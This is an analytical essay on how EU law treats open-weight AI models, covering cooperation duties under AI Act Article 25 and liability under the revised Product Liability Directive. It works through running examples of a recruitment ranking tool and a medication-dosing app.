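Article 25(2) requires the original provider of a system to help the company that takes it over. Under the wording in place since July 2026, this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It also does not apply to a developer that published only weights, because that developer never provided a system.

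Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the system provider to specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the system provider needs to comply. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that, before the Act was amended, parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers. The final text explicitly names AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

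The Act therefore requires the original developer in the running example to have such an agreement with the company that built the ranking tool. But the company accepted a standard licence, and the developer does not know that the company exists. Article 53(2) also exempts many open-weight developers from preparing documentation for integrators, so a developer might owe one integrator information under Article 25(4) that it never had to write down for integrators in general. The Act does not set out how to reconcile the two provisions.

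In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to the CERRE report, Schnurr (2026) proposes limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers with a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless their conduct showed they had accepted it. This would stop high-risk duties from spreading to suppliers with no connection to high-risk uses, but a company that only downloaded the weights would be entitled to nothing from the supplier under Article 25(4). Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the series support or input, though the conclusions are Schnurr's own.

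Critics of the Act raised the underlying problem early. Engler and Renda objected that the Commission's original 2021 proposal assumed a linear value chain, in which one company places a system on the market and answers for it. In reality, several companies may each hold part of the information. The ranking tool shows which parts an integrator is likely to lack:

| What the system provider needs to know | Where it can find out |
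|---|---|
| How accurately and fairly the tool ranks applicants | Its own tests |
| What the tool did in a particular case | Its own logs, or those of the employers using it |
| Which risks the developer found and reduced | The developer's published reports, if any |
| What data the developer used for the original training | The developer's public summary, which may lack detail |
| Whether the model has failed in other products | The developer or other integrators |

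Open weights help with the first two rows. Schnurr accepts that a company can in principle test the final system's performance independently, although information from suppliers makes it easier to find out why it fails. The company could run thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and repeat the test after every change. It can also record everything the model does, whereas integrators using a hosted model typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

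But the company cannot recover the training data from the weights, and testing may miss a flaw that appears only when the input contains an unusual phrase. Training data for high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative. It is unclear whether an integrator must meet this requirement only for its own 1 billion tokens or also for the developer's 15 trillion. If the requirement covers both, the company could hardly show compliance without the developer's help.

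Another reply is that the integrator chooses how the model is used. The model's developer cannot assess the risks of a recruitment tool it has never seen, while the integrator can pick a better-documented model or decide not to build the tool. This is a good reason to hold the integrator responsible for how the tool performs, but a weaker one for holding it responsible for facts that only the developer knows.

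Developers could close part of the gap without negotiating with anyone. Schnurr recommends that suppliers publish information that is neither sensitive nor specific to one customer, and state which version it covers. Public notices of newly discovered flaws would be especially useful for open-weight models, because developers cannot contact people who downloaded the weights anonymously.

### Deployers that become system providers by accident

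CERRE warns, however, that a low threshold for changing a system's purpose could turn many deployers into system providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. It gives the example of a university whose lecturers use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' work themselves. The sample answers may still influence the marks. If this made the university a system provider, it would need a conformity assessment for a tool that it neither built nor technically changed.

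The university has a defence in the wording of Article 25(1)(c), which applies to those who "modify the intended purpose". That phrase suggests a decision by the organisation rather than the habits of individual lecturers. The university could also argue that the assistant qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3) because it only does preparatory work. However, the draft guidelines may make that exemption narrower than many companies expect, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

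Restrictions on high-risk use make both problems worse. The original system provider has good reason to adopt them because they protect it. But if an employer uses the system for recruitment anyway, the employer can become the system provider and have no right under Article 25(2) to the documentation it needs.

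## Who pays when a product built on an open-weight model causes damage

Suppose the medication app in the running example recommends ten times the correct dose, and a user who takes it suffers lasting kidney damage. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, she can claim compensation from the company that sells the app. Whether she can also claim from the model's original developer depends partly on how it released the weights.

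### Whether weights are software

The app is clearly a product, because Article 4(1) of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) defines products to include software. Under recital 13, it makes no difference whether the software runs on her phone or on a company's servers.

A court would probably treat a bare file of weights as software, though this is less clear than for an app. Recital 13 excludes information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software". Weights somewhat resemble information because they are a list of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it. But the recital covers software because it can cause damage when it runs, and a computer uses the weights to calculate every answer. The Directive also covers digital manufacturing files, such as designs for a 3D printer, because machines act on them.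 A developer could reply that lawmakers listed those files expressly and did not list weights. The question matters mainly for claims against the original developer, because the company is liable for its app as a whole, including the model inside it.

The company might instead argue that the app only gave the user information. In the *Krone* case, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed wrong health advice. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) suggests that AI companies might rely on this judgment, but notes that a newspaper is a much simpler case. The argument seems weak for the app because it calculates a dose from what the user enters, while a newspaper prints the same text for everyone. The software itself also makes the error.

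### When a free release is commercial

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software if its development or supply is non-commercial (Article 2(2)). Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the software's developer is not. The manufacturer is therefore liable even for flaws that were in the weights when it downloaded them.

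The exclusion normally covers a university that publishes weights for research, but it is less clear when it covers a company. Under recital 14, putting software on an open repository counts as making it available on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity. The recital gives two clear signs of commercial activity, which are charging a price and collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that allows free, anonymous downloads does neither of these things.

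A free product can still be commercial under Article 4(7), and recital 26 gives the example of a sponsoring campaign. If the original developer sells a hosted version of the same model and gives away the weights to attract customers, the release resembles a free sample. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner who builds his own software, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that he would not rely on the open-source exclusion for a free tool on his company's website, though he is not certain. But if everything a company released were commercial, the exclusion would do little for the many firms that contribute to open-source software. A court might distinguish a research side project from the free version of a company's main product.

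Licences that forbid commercial use or modification do not meet recital 14's description of free and open-source software, so Article 2(2) does not protect a developer who releases a model under one. If the release is non-commercial, the developer can still rely on Article 11(1)(a), which exempts manufacturers that prove they did not place the product on the market.

### Substantial modification under the Directive

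The company is liable for the app whether or not its fine-tune was substantial, because it developed the app and sells it under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer under Article 4(10). The Directive's modification rule matters more for a fine-tuner that changes someone else's product and passes it on. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer.

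If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification of a product, Article 4(18) uses that threshold. For a high-risk AI system, it is the AI Act's definition, which depends on whether the change affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. For much other software, it may be the definition in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and connected devices. That definition depends on whether the change affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. It is unclear whether such a threshold also determines what counts as a substantial modification for dangers unrelated to security.

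Where product safety law has no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It introduces a new danger, alters an existing one, or makes harm more likely or more severe.

Recital 39 joins similar conditions with "or", which would catch many more modifications, but the article takes precedence.

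Liability under the Directive does not depend on training compute. The one-third criterion comes from the European Commission's guidelines on models, which the Commission's FAQ says "apply solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws". Suppose the company sold its fine-tuned model to app developers instead of building the app. Fine-tuning used about 1/5,000 of the compute threshold, but it turned a general model into one that recommends doses. That creates a risk of overdose, so the modification would probably be substantial under the Directive if the original developer had not foreseen this use. A company that trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens of general text would exceed the one-third threshold, but it might not have made a substantial modification under the Directive if the model did the same things as before at no greater risk.

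Open licences make it harder to decide what is outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a modification is within that control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this would make a commercial developer answerable for every fine-tune of its model and exclude fine-tuners from Article 8(2). Recital 18 suggests a narrower reading, because it says that a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. However, a licence actively gives permission, and the recital is about integration rather than modification. Still, the recital's main example is an appliance maker that agrees to let a third party supply updates, which is quite different from giving strangers a general permission.

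A manufacturer also keeps control while it can supply updates. According to Bertuzzi, this could make it hard for AI developers to show that a modification happened outside their control. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told him that the concept ignores how software develops and how much its features depend on use. The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights but cannot install them in other companies' products. The Directive does not specify whether publishing them is enough to count as control.

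The company clearly controls its app, so under Article 11(2) it stays liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If the developer published weights that fixed the dosing error, the company would take a considerable risk by keeping the old ones.

Older products may also come under the new rules if a company substantially modifies or updates them after the start date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Under recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as newly supplied when the change is made, and Article 17 starts a new ten-year period for claims.

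### Defects in a part the modification did not affect

Article 11(1)(g) exempts a modifier from liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. Only those liable as modifiers under Article 8(2) can use this defence, so the company cannot use it for the app, where it is liable as the manufacturer of the whole product. The company could use the defence if it had sold only the fine-tuned model.

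The defence makes sense for a refurbished car with new brakes and an old, faulty airbag, but it is hard to apply to a neural network. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights slightly, and in a standard language model most of them help to produce every answer. No group of weights is dedicated to dosing the way an airbag is dedicated to cushioning a crash. If "part" means a physical part, a fine-tuner that adjusted all the weights could probably never use the defence.

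A court could instead treat a particular behaviour as a part. The fine-tuner would enter the injured user's question into the original model, with the same settings. If the original also recommended the tenfold dose, this would be good evidence that the error predated the fine-tuning. Recital 39 gives the purpose of the defence as a fair apportionment of risk, which supports this reading, though the word "part" does not describe a behaviour well.

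An adapter makes the test for this defence more convenient, but it does not prove that the defect came from upstream. The original weights stay frozen and the added ones are in a separate file. In a common design, a layer that turned an input x into Wx now produces Wx + BAx, where W is the frozen set of weights and A and B are the small trained ones. Every later layer then receives a different input, so the adapter can change any answer the model gives even though W stays the same. Switching the adapter off and asking the question again gives the same evidence as running a saved copy of the original model.

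### Proving the defect

The user may find it easiest to rely on Article 10(2)(c), under which the court presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A tenfold dose is arguably just as obvious a malfunction, provided she can show what the app told her. The court would also presume a defect if the law required the app to keep logs and the app could not do so.

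Smaller errors, such as a dose slightly too high for someone with weak kidneys, are harder to prove as defects. If proving a defect is excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that one is likely. Under recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works. The effect of this rule in national courts is hard to foresee, which is why Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, described it to Bertuzzi as a "loose cannon".

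Breaches of safety law also help claimants. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) lists the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws whose mandatory safety requirements, if breached, can trigger a presumption of defect. For example, if an app ignored a cybersecurity requirement and an attacker used the gap to wipe a user's private files, the user could rely on the breach to have the app presumed defective. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the manufacturer's liability (Article 13). Bertuzzi expects defects to be much easier to prove for applications than for models, because the AI Act is stricter about applications.

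The company has to disclose only relevant evidence at its disposal, and courts must protect trade secrets. It can hand over its fine-tuning data, tests and logs, and recital 42 allows a court to make the company compile them into a new document. The company never had the original developer's training records, so the user would have to sue the developer as well to get them under the Directive.

### Three versions of the injury

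Assume that the user's losses come to €90,000 and that the error was already in the original weights.

If a university released the weights non-commercially, the company pays the full €90,000. It cannot defend itself by showing that the university made the mistake, and it has no claim against the university under the Directive.

If the original developer released the weights commercially, the user can sue the company, the developer or both. They are jointly and severally liable under Article 12, so she can collect full compensation from either. To win against the developer, she must prove that the model itself was defective and made the app defective. If the developer is outside the EU, she may also be able to sue its importer or authorised representative.

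The developer's best defence is Article 11(1)(f), which applies if the defect is attributable to the app's design. The developer could argue that nobody should use a general language model for dosing without checking each answer against a medicines database. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This second defence is unlikely to work here, because language models are well known to get numbers wrong, but it might work for a flaw that no existing test could detect.

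A company that has paid compensation can seek a contribution from the developer under Article 14. If it paid €90,000 and a national court held the developer two-thirds responsible, it could recover €60,000. Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but Article 15 prevents such disclaimers from limiting the injured user's claim. A company's agreement not to seek recourse from the developer is valid under Article 12(2) if the developer of the defective software was a micro or small enterprise. For larger developers, the effect of a disclaimer between the two companies depends on national law. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German and Slovak drafts left out Article 12(2), and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

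Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the model for dosing and publishes the result for free, and a clinic builds it into a tool for its own patients. The hobbyist is not liable under the Directive, because the release was not commercial. The clinic probably is liable, because Article 4(10)(c) covers those who develop a product for their own use, and the clinic put the tool into service by using it. Public funding would not necessarily exempt the clinic, since recital 26 includes products made for publicly funded services. If the original developer's release was commercial, the patient might also be able to claim from that developer, because the error predates the hobbyist's changes.

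The result may be different if the hobbyist published a complete dosing app and the clinic used it unchanged. Because the clinic developed nothing, it would not be the manufacturer unless it presented the app as its own. The patient would probably have to sue the clinic for negligence under national law.

### The rejected applicant and the liability gap

An applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly places last may lose a job worth far more than €90,000, but the Directive gives her no claim for that loss. Under recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. She could claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, a test that is awkward to apply to a ranking. Otherwise she must rely on anti-discrimination, data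 protection or general tort law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company selling an AI agent under its brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

Critics of the current rules complain that, outside the Directive, a claimant often has to prove fault under one of 27 national systems. It may be hard to say who was at fault when a model, a fine-tune and an employer's settings all contributed. Critics also object that the Directive does not make non-commercial developers liable, so a person injured by an inherited defect may depend on a single small integrator for compensation. The Directive does not require the integrator to carry insurance. If the integrator is insolvent, Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes. Bertuzzi adds that small businesses may have to pay for defects that a large upstream firm caused.

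The exclusion for non-commercial developers is defensible. According to Recital 14, it is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, and a university facing unlimited claims over a free download might stop publishing weights. The integrator earns money from the product and can insure itself. That does not help the rejected applicant, however, because the obstacle to her claim is the type of loss she suffered.

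The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have kept national fault rules but made fault easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a presumption that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. It would therefore have helped the applicant only if national law already compensated her kind of loss. Stanciuc links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments, telling Parliament that the Council had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight.

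He was speaking in a debate on 22 October 2026, in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that people should be able to hold AI companies liable, just as they hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview shortly before the debate that fines punish companies without compensating victims.

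Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not apply yet. She considers more regulation a mistake while European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and argues that Europe must lead in AI development if it wants to shape global rules. Her own side is divided, however, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime. Jahangir's interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

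Van Sparrentak's comparison works less well for consumer products, because the new Directive already treats a dangerous AI app much like a dangerous charger. The comparison is stronger for harm during testing, before anyone has placed a product on the market. Kokalari's point about the AI Act does not address Benifei's argument, because the Act does not provide for compensation. But it is fair to ask how the new product liability rules work in practice before adding to them, and no court has applied them yet.

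### National laws in December 2026

In the summer, many member states were far from ready for the deadline of 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gave this overview with less than four months to go:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
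| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed Germany's law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its parliament still had no government bill as of 4 December.

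The national versions also differ somewhat. Finland's draft does not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, whereas Germany and several other countries keep that defence. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for how hard it must be for a claimant to prove a defect or causation before the court presumes it. The Directive does not expressly allow that variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

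A directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies, so injured people cannot enforce it against a company if their member state has not yet written it into national law. If the app injured a user in Austria before the new law was in force, she would have to rely on the 1988 product liability act, and it was disputed whether software counted as a product under that act. Austrian courts would have to interpret the act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allowed. If that failed, she might be able to claim damages from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.
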